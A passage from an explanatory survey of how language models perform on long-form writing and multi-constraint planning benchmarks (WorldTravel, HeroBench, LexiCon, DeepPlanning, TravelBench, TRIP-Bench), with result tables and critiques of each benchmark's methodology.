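The benchmark covers only English fiction, so its rates should not be applied directly to plans. A story mentions the same few characters on every page, so it has more chances to contradict an earlier statement than a plan for a tower, where the description of one floor rarely refers to another. A year-long diary about one family falls somewhere in between.

The types of error found in stories carry over better to plans, because dates, places, names and quantities make up much of any plan. Shifts in narrative tone hardly matter there. A gap of 30% between contradictory passages would be about 16 weeks in a yearly menu or 30 floors in the skyscraper. If contradictions in plans are as far apart as those in stories, a checker that compares only neighbouring parts will miss many of them.

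Contradictions are easier to check for in plans than in novels, because a contradiction in a plan is always a fault. A novelist may contradict an earlier passage on purpose to set up a twist, and a checker counts this as an error. Plans can also list dates, places and costs in separate fields, which ordinary code can compare without a judge model.

### Forcing the model to continue

The most direct way to prevent early stopping is to change the probabilities of tokens as the model writes. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* proposes GLoBo, a method that does this without training. A program counts the length of the current part. When the part reaches its target length, the program waits for the end of a sentence or line, then makes the next heading much more likely. If no sentence or line ends within a set margin, for example 100 tokens, it forces the heading. Until the final part, it also blocks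 the token that ends the text and closing phrases such as "I hope these...".

When asked for 100 parts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 15,651 words with GLoBo and 445 without it. The paper's headline gains, 148% more length and 69% less volatility, match a comparison with LongWriter-8B. Compared with Qwen2.5-7B alone, length grew 35-fold, but volatility fell only from 17.0% to 14.0%. GLoBo slowed generation from 20.4 to 18.2 tokens per second. It must know the headings in advance and needs access to the model's internal scores. It also doesn't control whether the model meets content requirements, such as including a garden on floor 75.

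### Outlines, separate parts and a record of facts

An outline could help with the gardens. A model would first list the 100 floors with a few words each, so it would apply "every 15 floors" just once, while the request is still close by. A program could then request the floors one at a time, each with its line from the outline. The model could no longer stop early, because the program would request every floor, and the requirement for floor 75 would come directly before that floor's description. An error in the outline would still carry through to the finished plan.

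An outline also doesn't cover details that the model invents later, such as the pool. The program could send all earlier floors with each request, but at 150 words per floor and 1.5 tokens per word, the model would have to read about 1.1 million tokens to write 22,500.

A record of facts is shorter. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, have a model write a story scene by scene around such a record:

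1. The program stores the facts that should never change, such as the characters' traits and the rules of the world. A second record holds what has happened so far, where everyone is and which threads are still open.
2. Before each scene, the model derives what must already be true, what the scene must change and what it must not change.
3. The model writes the scene, and the program checks it against these conditions. It looks more closely at sentences where the model seemed uncertain. (Li, Guo and colleagues had found that uncertainty was 12% to 19% higher in contradictory passages than in the text as a whole.)
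4. If the check fails, the model rewrites only the offending sentences.
5. The program adds the scene to the story, and its facts to the record, only after the scene has passed.

The test used 20 ConStory-Bench prompts, minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words, and three models from 2026: Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-nano. These are the average contradictions per 10,000 words:

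| Minimum length | Model alone | With DOME | With ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 6,000 words | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 12,000 words | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

DOME, which has an outline and a memory but no comparable check on each scene, helped at only one of three lengths. In ConWriter, removing the record of events raised the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 0.13 to 0.75, and removing only the check raised it to 0.68. A record therefore seems to help little unless the system checks new text against it.

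These rates are based on small counts. At 12,000 words, GPT-5.4-nano's rate fell by 59%, which reflects two detected contradictions in 20 stories without ConWriter and one with it. ConWriter also used between 3 and 13 times as many tokens as the model alone in a sample of five stories per model. GPT-5 could not reliably finish the 6,000- and 12,000-word stories with ConWriter because its repairs either left the error in place or broke the length requirement.

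ConWriter leaves out any scene that still fails after a fixed number of repairs. A reader might not notice a missing scene in a story, but a plan with a missing week is incomplete, so using this method for plans would replace some contradictions with omissions.

### Training on long outputs

The remaining remedy changes the model itself. LongWriter-8B is an existing model trained further on long texts. Yuhao Wu, the first author of *LongGenBench*, also helped develop LongWriter-Zero, which relies on reinforcement learning. In this method, a model writes many attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Either way, the developer does the extra work, and the user needs only one request.

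Training models for long outputs does make them write more. In *LIFEBENCH*, two LongWriter models scored 22 and 32 points higher than their original models when the target was 8,192 words. But across all exact-length targets, LongWriter-8B scored 31.9 against its original model's 38.1, and its average deviation from the requested length was 102%, up from 70%. LongWriter-Zero's stories for ConStory-Bench also overshot, averaging 13,393 words, a third more than the prompts' upper limit.

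Models that wrote longer outputs did not control the content better. LongWriter-Zero contradicted itself somewhat more often per 10,000 words than Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model. LongWriter-8B wrote the most words of any unmodified model in the 100-part test in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*. But it failed at every length, even with few parts, when particular parts had to contain a keyword or follow a theme.

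## Constraints that interact

An outline or a record of facts helps a model keep track of its earlier decisions. It helps less when a decision was wrong because of a condition that only matters later in the plan.

Suppose a visitor's day starts at 9:30 and her train leaves at 16:30. She wants to take a two-hour museum tour, which starts only at 10:00 or 14:00, and spend two hours in a gallery that closes at 13:00. She has booked lunch from 12:30 to 13:30. A planner that fills the day in order will probably pick the 10:00 tour, since nothing rules it out at that point. But the tour ends at 12:00, which leaves only half an hour for the gallery before lunch, and the gallery closes while she is eating. She can do everything only if she sees the gallery first and takes the 14:00 tour, which ends half an hour before her train.

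Constraints are coupled if a choice that meets one can make it impossible to meet another. Here the choice of tour decides whether the gallery visit is possible. In the skyscraper with 14 checks, no choice has this effect.

### The same number of conditions, more or fewer plans

The museum example also shows why the number of constraints is a poor measure of coupling. The table gives the number of workable combinations of gallery visit and tour when one detail of the day changes at a time, assuming that travel takes no time and that gallery visits start on the hour or half hour.

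| Version of the day | Conditions | Plans with the 10:00 tour | Plans with the 14:00 tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| No lunch booking | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Gallery closes at 16:00 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Train leaves at 15:30 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Three versions have five conditions each, but one allows three plans, another allows five and the third allows none. In the version with the earlier train, the visitor can combine any two of the tour, the gallery and the train, but not all three, so a checker that compared conditions only in pairs would miss the conflict.

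Papers disagree about how tightly TravelPlanner's constraints are coupled. *WorldTravel* calls them loosely coupled, while *HiMAP-Travel* attributes the benchmark's difficulty to coupling across days, because the days share a budget and no restaurant or attraction may be repeated. On TravelPlanner requests with five or more constraints, a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls succeeded 2.1% of the time, compared with 36.8% for HiMAP-Travel's own system.

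A budget links every purchase in a trip, but a planner who overspends on a hotel can often save the money on meals. If a museum admits visitors only at 10:00, the planner can't make up for a late arrival elsewhere in the schedule. The difficulty of planning depends on how much slack the constraints leave, which a count of constraints doesn't measure.

### Days with one workable timetable

WorldTravel, released in February 2026 by researchers mostly at ByteDance, deliberately leaves little slack in its schedules. Its 150 trip-planning tasks cover Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence, with 30 tasks per city and 10 to 23 constraints per task. An annotator writes an itinerary that works, then edits the web pages that the agent will read, marking slots as sold out, reducing ticket numbers and lengthening visits until the alternatives stop working. Often only one valid timetable is left.

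Each task has 6 to 13 hard constraints, all about time. For a visit i that starts at sᵢ and ends at fᵢ, they take four forms:

| Constraint | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entry slot | sᵢ ∈ Rᵢ | The visit starts at one of the bookable times Rᵢ |
| Opening hours | [sᵢ, fᵢ] ⊆ Wᵢ | The whole visit falls within the permitted hours Wᵢ |
| Minimum stay | fᵢ − sᵢ ≥ pᵢ | The visit lasts at least pᵢ |
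| Connection | sⱼ ≥ fᵢ + τᵢⱼ + δⱼ | The next visit, j, starts after the journey τᵢⱼ and an early-arrival margin δⱼ |

In one Berlin task, a family of four wants to see three sights on 5 August, with lunch and a late dinner. The reference solution puts the DDR Museum at 10:00 for at least two hours, the Berlin Story Bunker at 14:00 for at least four, and the cathedral at 18:30 for at least two. The family must reach each sight 15 minutes early. The bunker visit ends at 18:00 at the earliest, so the last condition in the table becomes 18:30 ≥ 18:00 + τ + 0:15. The journey to the cathedral, τ, can therefore take at most 15 minutes.

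A planner that swaps the museum and the bunker fails two checks for one mistake, because both entry times are then wrong. The grader requires the exact times in the reference solution, which is fair only if no other timetable works. A second person solved each task independently and an outside reviewer checked it, but the edits only "often" reduce a task to one solution, so the grader may reject some valid plans. It may also accept some invalid ones, because the published checks for hard constraints cover entry times, minimum stays and early arrival, and none seems to compare a stated journey with the map. An itinerary with an impossibly quick taxi ride might therefore pass.

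### What the models scored

The benchmark has three metrics:

- **Feasibility rate** is the share of tasks in which the itinerary meets every hard constraint.
- **Constraint violation** is the share of hard constraints that an itinerary breaks, averaged over all tasks.
- **Optimality given feasibility** is the share of soft constraints, on prices and the choice of hotel, that the feasible itineraries meet.

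The researchers ran ten models with tools that returned text, and seven of them again with tools that returned screenshots of web pages. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Model | Feasible, text | Violated, text | Feasible, screenshots | Violated, screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.67 | 21.92 | 19.33 | 33.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.33 | 25.76 | 14.00 | 30.86 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.67 | 32.85 | 2.67 | 47.98 |
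| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.67 | 32.87 | 8.00 | 40.10 |
| Doubao 1.8 Pro | 8.67 | 37.79 | 4.00 | 46.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.67 | 50.47 | – | – |

Five people with graduate-level education also attempted a sample of 30 tasks. They produced feasible itineraries 77.86% of the time and broke 6.48% of the hard constraints, so even careful people fail more than a fifth of these tasks. (No whole number of tasks out of 30 gives 77.86%, so the figure probably averages several people's attempts.)

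The third metric separates models less well. GPT-5.2 met 85.34% of soft constraints in its feasible text itineraries, about the same as the 84.76% that people met. But each model's figure covers only the tasks it solved, and Qwen3-235B solved only four.

### Taking away the easy conditions and the reading

Two further experiments help to separate coupling from the number of constraints and from the work of collecting information.

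In the first experiment, the prompt told models to ignore prices and hotel preferences and plan only the timetable. This removes many of the conditions (six of 18 in the Berlin task) but none that affect the schedule. GPT-5.2's feasibility rate in the text setting rose from 32.67% to 33.33%, or one more task out of 150. GPT-5.1 gained five tasks and Gemini 3 Pro four, while Doubao 1.8 Pro went from 13 feasible tasks to 27. The extra conditions therefore made almost no difference for the best model but hindered a weaker one, probably by taking up effort that the timetable needed.

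The second experiment supplied the slots, opening hours, minimum stays, journey times and arrival margins in one structured file, so models no longer had to look anything up. Five models tried 30 tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 11, the same as before, and DeepSeek v3.2's total was also unchanged. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved one more than before, and Doubao solved three fewer.

The sample is small, but a large benefit from having the data would have shown up. Models still had to decide from the user's wording whether to plan a quick or an in-depth visit, so the task involved more than scheduling.

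### One mistake, several failed checks

WorldTravel reports enough detail to test whether errors cluster. If each of a plan's n checks passed independently with the same probability p, the whole plan would succeed with probability pⁿ. The table derives p from each violation rate and averages pⁿ over the benchmark's tasks (57 with 6 to 8 hard constraints, 38 with 9 or 10, and 55 with 11 to 13). All figures in the table are percentages.

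| Planner | Hard constraints met | Feasible plans if errors were independent | Feasible plans observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.5 | 54 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.2, text | 78.1 | 11 | 32.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, text | 74.2 | 7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 67.1 | 3 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2, screenshots | 66.8 | 3 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, text | 49.5 | 0.3 | 2.7 |

Every planner produced more feasible plans than predicted if errors were independent, and most models produced at least three times as many as predicted, so errors cluster strongly. The prediction for people is rougher because their 30 tasks may have a different mix. GPT-5.2's infeasible plans broke about a third of their hard constraints on average.

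The results by type of constraint suggest where the clusters start. GPT-5.2 met every minimum stay in 75 of the 150 tasks, every early-arrival condition in 113 and every entry-time condition in 51. Its plan was fully feasible in 49 tasks, which means that all but two of the 51 plans with correct entry times met every other constraint too. This fits the idea that the entry times determine the rest of the day, but it would also happen if some tasks were easy in every respect. The published totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

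The failures are not mainly spread out at one per plan, a pattern that competing conditions could have produced. This may be because a solution always exists and a misplaced visit tends to push others out of place.

### Is there a limit at ten constraints?

The researchers conclude that models hit a capacity limit at about ten constraints, meaning hard constraints, since every task has at least ten constraints in total. The ten models' average feasibility rate falls quickly as hard constraints accumulate. The last column shows what the rate would be if each added constraint reduced it by the same proportion, starting from the first group.

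| Hard constraints | Average feasibility | Steady decline from the first group |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 36.3% | 36% |
| 8–9 | 18.3% | 27% |
| 10–11 | 3.4% | 19% |
| 12 or more | 3.1% | 14% |

The drop is much steeper than a steady decline, so the researchers are right that something changes. Rates then level off, though they are so close to zero that they have little room to fall. GPT-5.2 stayed above 40% up to nine constraints and fell to 13.5% at ten or eleven. GLM-4.6 started at 28.1% and fell to zero at ten or eleven.

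It is less clear whether the number of constraints causes the drop. Annotators built each difficult scenario once and then made several tasks from it by varying the travellers, tickets or menus, so one nearly impossible timetable can lower the scores for a whole group of tasks. Tasks with more hard constraints also tend to have more visits and more fixed entry times, and no experiment varied the number of constraints while keeping the schedule equally tight.

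The results of the experiment with supplied data also fit badly with a limit at ten constraints. Its 30 tasks were reportedly the most tightly coupled, with five fixed entry times each. If every visit also has a minimum stay, as in the two tasks printed in full, each task has at least ten hard constraints and should be nearly impossible. But the five models solved 18.0% of these tasks in the ordinary setting, compared with 17.3% of all 150 tasks. The sample may have been less selective than described, since the published prompt contains data only for Berlin, which has exactly 30 tasks.

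The evidence supports a steep decline between eight and eleven hard constraints on these tasks for models from late 2025, but not a general limit of ten.

### Hundreds of actions in one program

Planning a day in Berlin involves only a few decisions, while *HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) tests much longer chains of dependent steps in a simplified role-playing game. The world has 70 locations, 25 kinds of monster and 208 items. A typical task is to defeat a particular monster. This requires better equipment, which in turn requires materials, and the character must get some of those from other monsters or by refining other materials.

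The model receives the rules and the relevant part of the world in one prompt of 1,000 to 11,000 tokens. It answers with a Python program, which a simulator runs once, so the model can't use the result to correct its plan.

Constraints interact most in the choice of equipment. In one turn, a weapon with attack a does a(1 + b/100) − a(r/100) damage, where b is the percentage bonus from other equipment and r is the monster's percentage resistance to that type of damage. In an invented example, a fire sword has attack 20, an air staff has attack 18, and the monster resists 25% of fire damage. The sword does 15 damage and the staff 18, so the staff is better. A ring that adds 30% to fire damage raises the sword's damage to 20 × 1.3 − 5 = 21 and doesn't affect the staff. The best weapon therefore depends on the ring, and the materials needed depend on both.

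The code that generates combat tasks searches for a set of equipment in which every piece is needed to win, so fighting with even one piece missing means losing.

Tasks take about 40 actions at the easiest level and about 663 at the ninth. These figures overstate how much a model has to write. Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning produced about 1,600 tokens per plan for tasks averaging about 330 actions, so its programs probably used loops or quantities. The number of separate milestones, such as obtaining an item or beating a monster, rises from 6 to 39 and is a better measure of the planning horizon.

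Anokhin and colleagues ran the models on 180 tasks, 20 at each of nine levels. They also tested the five strongest models on two harder versions of level nine. In one, the character starts without any crafting skill and has to practise on simple items first. The other adds distractors, attractive items that the character can never make because an ingredient is missing. The table shows success rates in percent.

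| Model | Levels 1–9 | Level 9 only | With skill practice | With practice and distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 91.7 | 80 | 65 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 83.9 | 55 | 15 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| o3 | 60.6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 44.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the three right-hand columns, one task is worth five points, so small differences mean little, but GPT-5's fall from 11 solved tasks to 3 is large. Skill practice barely changes the number of milestones (39 to 41), but it makes the order of work matter more, because the character can't make an item until earlier work has raised the skill for it. It also adds about 270 actions, so the longer plans may account for some of the fall. Distractors made little difference to GPT-5 or Grok-4.

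o3 failed 39.4% of the tasks, mostly because it chose the wrong equipment. This was its only mistake in 21.7% of all tasks, and in another 7.8% it also made mistakes in carrying out the plan, such as gathering too little of a resource. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar pattern, with only 1.1% of its plans failing through execution mistakes alone. Both models could count materials and navigate the map, but they had more trouble finding a combination of items that worked together. GPT-5 and Grok-4 chose the wrong equipment much less often, in 9.4% and 4.5% of tasks.

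Written reasoning helped a great deal, and extra attempts didn't make up for its absence. Qwen3-32B solved 75% of level-two tasks within ten attempts with reasoning, but 30% within 200 attempts without it.

On level-three tasks, the smaller model GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 15% of the time alone and 60% of the time when a critic, a second model instance, reviewed its breakdown of the task. A more elaborate team of specialised agents succeeded 10% of the time.

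### New rules for old puzzles

The constraints in WorldTravel and HeroBench are coupled from the start, which makes it hard to say how much each one contributes. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) starts from puzzles without extra constraints and adds constraints one by one.

A solver first finds the shortest plan for the original puzzle. The generator then looks for constraints that this plan violates, while keeping the puzzle solvable and avoiding redundant constraints. Templates then turn the puzzle into ordinary English. The five types of constraint concern the whole course of the plan. The examples here apply them to block puzzles.

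| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Always | The red block never touches the table |
| Sometime | At some point, blue is on green |
| At most once | Yellow is on red for at most one unbroken stretch |
| Sometime before | If red is ever on blue, green was on the table earlier |
| Sometime after | If the hand ever holds yellow, yellow is on red then or later |

In one of the printed examples, an agent in a small building has to reach a red ball. Without constraints, it can go through a green door and get there in four actions. The example then adds three constraints: the green door must stay locked, the agent must be in room 1 at some point, and after that a purple box must end up in room 3. The shortest plan now has 14 actions, because the agent has to carry the box and go around through two other doors.

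Only two of these three constraints limit the plan. The agent starts in room 1, so it satisfies the second before its first move. Saying that a model handled three constraints here would overstate the result, which is another reason to be careful with constraint counts.

The three printed attempts at this puzzle fail in different ways. o3 tries to pick up the box without walking over to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet puts an object down in front of a door, which the rules forbid. DeepSeek-R1 ignores the box.

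Mantenoglou and colleagues tested models in five settings: this building, block puzzles, parcel deliveries, the box-pushing game Sokoban and household tasks. Each setting had 30 problems for each number of constraints (1, 3, 5, 7 and 10), and models had to find the shortest valid plan. Models without reasoning typically failed when there was more than one constraint. Reasoning models often succeeded with a few, but most of them failed to produce a valid plan of any length for most problems with ten.

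o3's full results on block puzzles are published. The last row of the table shows what would happen if every constraint multiplied the chance of success by 0.76.

| Constraints | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, shortest plan found | 76% | 30% | 26% | 10% | 0% |
| Steady decline | 76% | 44% | 25% | 15% | 6% |

The two rows are reasonably close, given only 30 problems per column. Most of the decline comes between one and three constraints, with no sudden drop near ten like the one in the WorldTravel results.

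Even here, each added constraint tends to lengthen the shortest plan, so length changes along with number and coupling. The models wrote more reasoning for longer plans but also made more mistakes in them. Monti et al. (2026) tried to isolate length in *SokoBench* by using simple Sokoban puzzles, and found that performance consistently fell once a solution needed more than 25 moves. A model can therefore do worse on a plan with ten constraints partly because the plan is long.

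LexiCon's scores are lower than a test of constraints alone would give, because a plan must be the shortest possible as well as valid. They are also noisier, because when a model names an action in the wrong format, the checker replaces it with the permitted action whose spelling is closest. This affected 96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Sokoban plans with ten constraints and 81% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's household plans, so some of those plans may have failed or passed because of the replacement.

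The solver had no such trouble with the puzzles, and generating and checking a problem took about a tenth as long as a model took to answer it. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests one reason for the gap. The model looked ahead and sometimes backtracked, but it didn't keep several candidate plans open at once. It tried to find one valid plan and then shorten it. This can miss the shortest plan when that plan starts differently from the one the model found.

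### Coupling in the newest results

The newest models tested in the papers that introduced these benchmarks are from 2025: GPT-5 and Grok-4 for HeroBench, GPT-5 for LexiCon, and GPT-5.2 for WorldTravel. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) lists WorldTravel among ByteDance's tests for its Seed2.0 models. Other tests of newer models show large gains where the constraints leave some slack.

Qi and colleagues' July 2026 travel benchmark checks whether plans leave enough time for each journey within a day. Agents can look up the exact journey time the scorer uses for free, so a violation means the agent either didn't look it up or didn't allow enough time for it. Failure rates ranged from 13.3% for GPT-5.6 to 93.8% for the weakest agent, the widest spread of any check.

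GPT-5.6 did far better on the newer benchmark than GPT-5.2 did on WorldTravel, but the tasks differ. An agent in the newer benchmark can often choose another attraction or move a visit, while WorldTravel's annotators blocked such changes. GPT-5.5 showed the same contrast on Sharma and Sharma's scheduling problems, solving nearly all the factory problems, which always have an easy solution, but very few of the hardest projects with limited resources.

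## Plans whose facts must be looked up

A request to design a skyscraper contains everything the model needs, but a request to plan a real trip does not. It gives the destination and dates, and the model must look up train times, museum hours and hotel prices in a database. The model has to think of each question itself, such as whether a museum closes on Mondays. It then has to carry each answer correctly into the plan, perhaps a hundred queries later. This is why GPT-4-Turbo produced far fewer perfect TravelPlanner itineraries when it had to collect the facts itself.

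Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, built *DeepPlanning* to test agents that must search, meet local conditions and balance the whole plan at once. They released it in January 2026 and published it in July in the proceedings of ACL, the main computational linguistics conference. It has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks in English. Each travel task comes with nine search tools and about 7,700 records on average, and each shopping task with 15 tools and about 170 records. The agent may make up to 400 tool calls per task.

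A sample itinerary shows how much an agent has to look up. Three people take a two-day trip from Hefei to Nanjing. The plan gives the distance, duration and fare of ten journeys within the city. To get these, the agent must find the coordinates of both ends of each journey and then query the route. The travellers wait 23 minutes outside the Nanjing Museum, which opens at 9:00, and the plan's costs total 2,923 RMB.

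### Building a task backwards

Zhang and colleagues start from a solution and add conditions around it:

1. They choose a departure city, a destination and dates, or, for shopping, a set of products with a common theme.
2. They add the user's conditions, such as a flight after 7:00 or the highest-rated restaurant near a sight.
3. They add obstacles that only the tools reveal. An important attraction may be closed on the planned day, or a flight may have two seats left for a party of four.
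4. They adjust the records until exactly one best solution remains.
5. A language model turns the conditions into a conversational request, and people check the wording, the logic and the solution.

Working backwards from a solution guarantees that one exists, which is hard to do when the request is written first. In shopping tasks, the obstacles are mostly discounts. Suppose one pair of shoes costs 280 yuan, another costs 310, and a coupon takes 50 yuan off purchases above 300. The 310-yuan pair then costs 260 yuan and is the right choice. The agent may also have to look up the user's shoe size and address, which the request often omits.

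The benchmark's shopping grader compares the agent's cart with a single reference cart, so if the reference is wrong, every correct answer fails. The travel grader accepts any itinerary that passes its checks.

### Eight dimensions and 21 checkpoints

For travel, a language model converts the itinerary into a fixed format and code does the checking. The agent has to write in a strict line-by-line style, which should make conversion errors rarer than with free prose. The code then applies 21 checkpoints in eight dimensions:

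| Dimension | Checkpoints | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Route | 3 | Right number of days, return to the starting city, connected intercity journeys |
| Database | 4 | Every hotel, attraction, meal and journey exists |
| Structure | 4 | Known accommodation, days that end there, enough meals and attractions |
| Time | 2 | No overlaps, realistic transfer times |
| Opening hours | 3 | Open attractions, open restaurants, no closure days |
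| Duration | 2 | Visits and meals of a reasonable length |
| Cost | 1 | Correct sums |
| Variety | 2 | Different meals and different attractions |

A plan earns an eighth of the "commonsense" score for each dimension in which it passes every checkpoint. It also gets a "personalized" score, which is 1 if it meets all of the user's conditions and 0 otherwise. The composite score is the average of the two. Whole-plan success, which Zhang and colleagues call case accuracy, requires both the commonsense and personalized scores to be perfect.

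The composite score falls further for a missing hotel amenity than for overlapping activities, though most travellers would mind the overlap more. If two activities overlap and everything else is right, the plan loses one of eight dimensions and its composite is 94%. If the timetable is perfect but the hotel lacks the washing machine the user wanted, the composite is 50%.

### Two scores, two winners

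On 3 March 2026 Zhang and colleagues updated the leaderboard and added five models, including Claude Opus 4.6. These are some of the travel results, in percent, averaged over four runs. All models except Qwen3.5-Plus ran with reasoning.

| Model | Commonsense | Personalized | Composite | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1 | 80.3 | 83.2 | 61.5 |
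| Qwen3.5-Plus, no reasoning | 83.6 | 79.9 | 81.6 | 26.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.3 | 70.9 | 75.1 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5 | 78.7 | 65.9 | 72.3 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1 | 57.7 | 62.4 | 5.9 |

GPT-5.2 leads on all three partial scores, but Claude Opus 4.6 produces a perfect plan almost twice as often because its failures are concentrated in fewer plans. Although GPT-5.2 failed an average of 0.92 dimensions per plan, compared with 1.11 for Opus 4.6, 65% of its plans had some flaw, compared with 38.5% of Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.2's flawed plans failed 1.4 dimensions on average, and Opus 4.6's failed 2.9.

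If every dimension passed independently at each model's average rate, GPT-5.2 would get 31% of plans entirely right and Opus 4.6 would get 24%. GPT-5.2's actual rate is close to its predicted rate, while Opus 4.6's is two and a half times its predicted rate.

Most of GPT-5.2's flawed plans met all of the user's conditions. These plans, 48.3% of its total, failed only on something the user hadn't mentioned, such as opening hours or arithmetic. The same was true of 18.8% of Opus 4.6's plans. The leaderboard doesn't break scores down by dimension, so it doesn't show whether one recurring error explains GPT-5.2's higher figure.

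The composite gap between the two models is 2.6 points, which may be partly noise. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (October 2026) ran small models on the travel tasks and found a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. Its threshold for a real difference between two four-run averages is 3.5 points. The leaderboard averages over more tasks, so its noise should be smaller. The whole-plan gap of 26.5 points is far too large to be noise.

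### What the correction changed

The March update also changed several shopping tasks and corrected the reference answers for some of them. The travel scores of earlier models stayed the same, but their shopping scores changed by very different amounts. The share of entirely correct carts rose from 54.2% to 61.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 10.6% to 38.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning, but fell from 44.2% to 42.1% for GPT-5.

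DeepSeek's gain equals about 33 of the 120 tasks, so either the update affected at least that many or something else changed between the runs. The change log doesn't include the number of affected tasks. Scores from before and after March are therefore not comparable, and shopping ranks from the first release are unreliable. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, moved from 2.5 points behind GPT-5.2 to 0.2 points ahead.

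The newest entries on the official leaderboard are still from March, so it has no scores for the leading models of late 2026. Later researchers have mostly kept the model fixed and varied the software around it. *HyperMCTS* (September 2026) compares search methods on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Qwen models. *HGM-Dual* (October 2026) tunes an agent's software on 60 tasks and evaluates it on 120, half of them new, to see whether the gains carry over.

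### Longer trips and 140 failed runs

Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast on trips of two to seven days. Composite scores fell for all three as the trips got longer. They explain that a longer trip requires more information and that a small mistake on one day can spread to later days.

The scoring may also contribute to the decline. One checkpoint requires every restaurant to be open at mealtime, and a two-day trip like the one to Nanjing has three meals, while a similar seven-day trip has 13. An agent that gets each meal right 98% of the time would pass this checkpoint on 94% of the short trips and 77% of the long ones. The decline therefore doesn't show that mistakes spread between days. Counting errors per meal or per journey would help show whether they do.

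Models that searched more tended to score higher. GPT-5.2 made about 224 tool calls per travel task, and Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning made about 73. GPT-5.2 mostly worked step by step, whereas GPT-5.1 sent many queries at once. GPT-5.2 took nearly ten times as many turns as GPT-5.1 and scored 12.7% higher.

To find out what went wrong, Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5, 80 in travel and 60 in shopping. One run can contain several errors, which they divided into three groups:

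- **Information.** The agent never makes a necessary query, calls a tool wrongly, or finds a fact and then misstates it. In one example, a price of 100 yuan in the database becomes 150 in the itinerary. Agents often skipped travel times between sights, and more often when the user wanted more sights.
- **Local reasoning.** The agent has the facts but breaks a condition at one point in the plan. Conditions that the user never stated, such as the number of seats left, accounted for 86 errors in travel and 21 in shopping.
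- **Global optimisation.** The parts don't fit together. This was the largest group, with 101 errors in travel and 52 in shopping.

Missing information was thus not the most common recorded error, though the error groups are not fully separate. An agent that never queried a journey time may produce a timetable with an overlap, and an annotator could reasonably attribute the error to either the search or the timetable. The global group also includes repeated types of restaurant, which an agent can avoid with little or no optimisation.

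WorldTravel also suggests that missing facts explain only part of the problem, since supplying all the data did not help GPT-5.2. How an agent receives the facts can matter more, as the benchmark's screenshot setting showed.

### Users who hold back or change their minds

*DeepPlanning* tells the agent that the request is complete and forbids it to ask questions. Real users leave things out, change their minds and sometimes make requests that can't be met. Three other benchmarks simulate such users with a language model.

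In TravelBench, the user has preferences that the agent can learn only by asking. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, took real requests from Amap, a Chinese map service. An agent can answer 500 of them directly, 500 need a conversation, and 100 can't be fulfilled. To separate the first two kinds, they ran two models three times each on every request, and put a request in the conversation set if no run finished without asking the user a question.

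TravelBench has no whole-plan success rate. A judge model rates each conversation from 1 to 5 on its planning, use of information, presentation and questions. The scores, on a scale of 100, differ sharply between the three sets:

| Model | Conversation | Direct | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen-Plus | 62.6 | 82.6 | 83.7 |
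| Kimi-K2 (September 2025) | 50.0 | 61.6 | 94.0 |

The best planner missed about half of the impossible requests, and the model that recognised most of them was the weakest planner of the four. The last column needs some caution because Cheng and colleagues test impossible requests separately, with an instruction to output a special tag when a request can't be fulfilled. A model that always output the tag would score 100%. Mixing possible and impossible requests under the same instructions, as Qi and colleagues do in their July 2026 benchmark, would show when a model does this.

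*TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in conversations with users who keep revising their requests. The user may add, replace or withdraw a condition, return to an earlier version of the plan or point out a mistake. Conversations can last up to 15 user turns, and an agent may need more than 150 tool calls. TRIP-Bench is the only one of the three with a whole-plan success rate. The strict rate counts only plans that pass every check, while the loose rate allows two flaws in the schedule and one broken user condition. The table gives results, in percent, for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the best model tested.

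| Set | What the user does | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 2–6 conditions | Adds, changes and withdraws conditions | 66 | 49 |
| Medium, 7–10 conditions | Also asks for corrections and explanations | 55 | 13 |
| Hard, long conversation | Reveals conditions in small steps | 44 | 14 |
| Hard, impossible requests | Asks for something impossible, then backs down | 18 | 0 |
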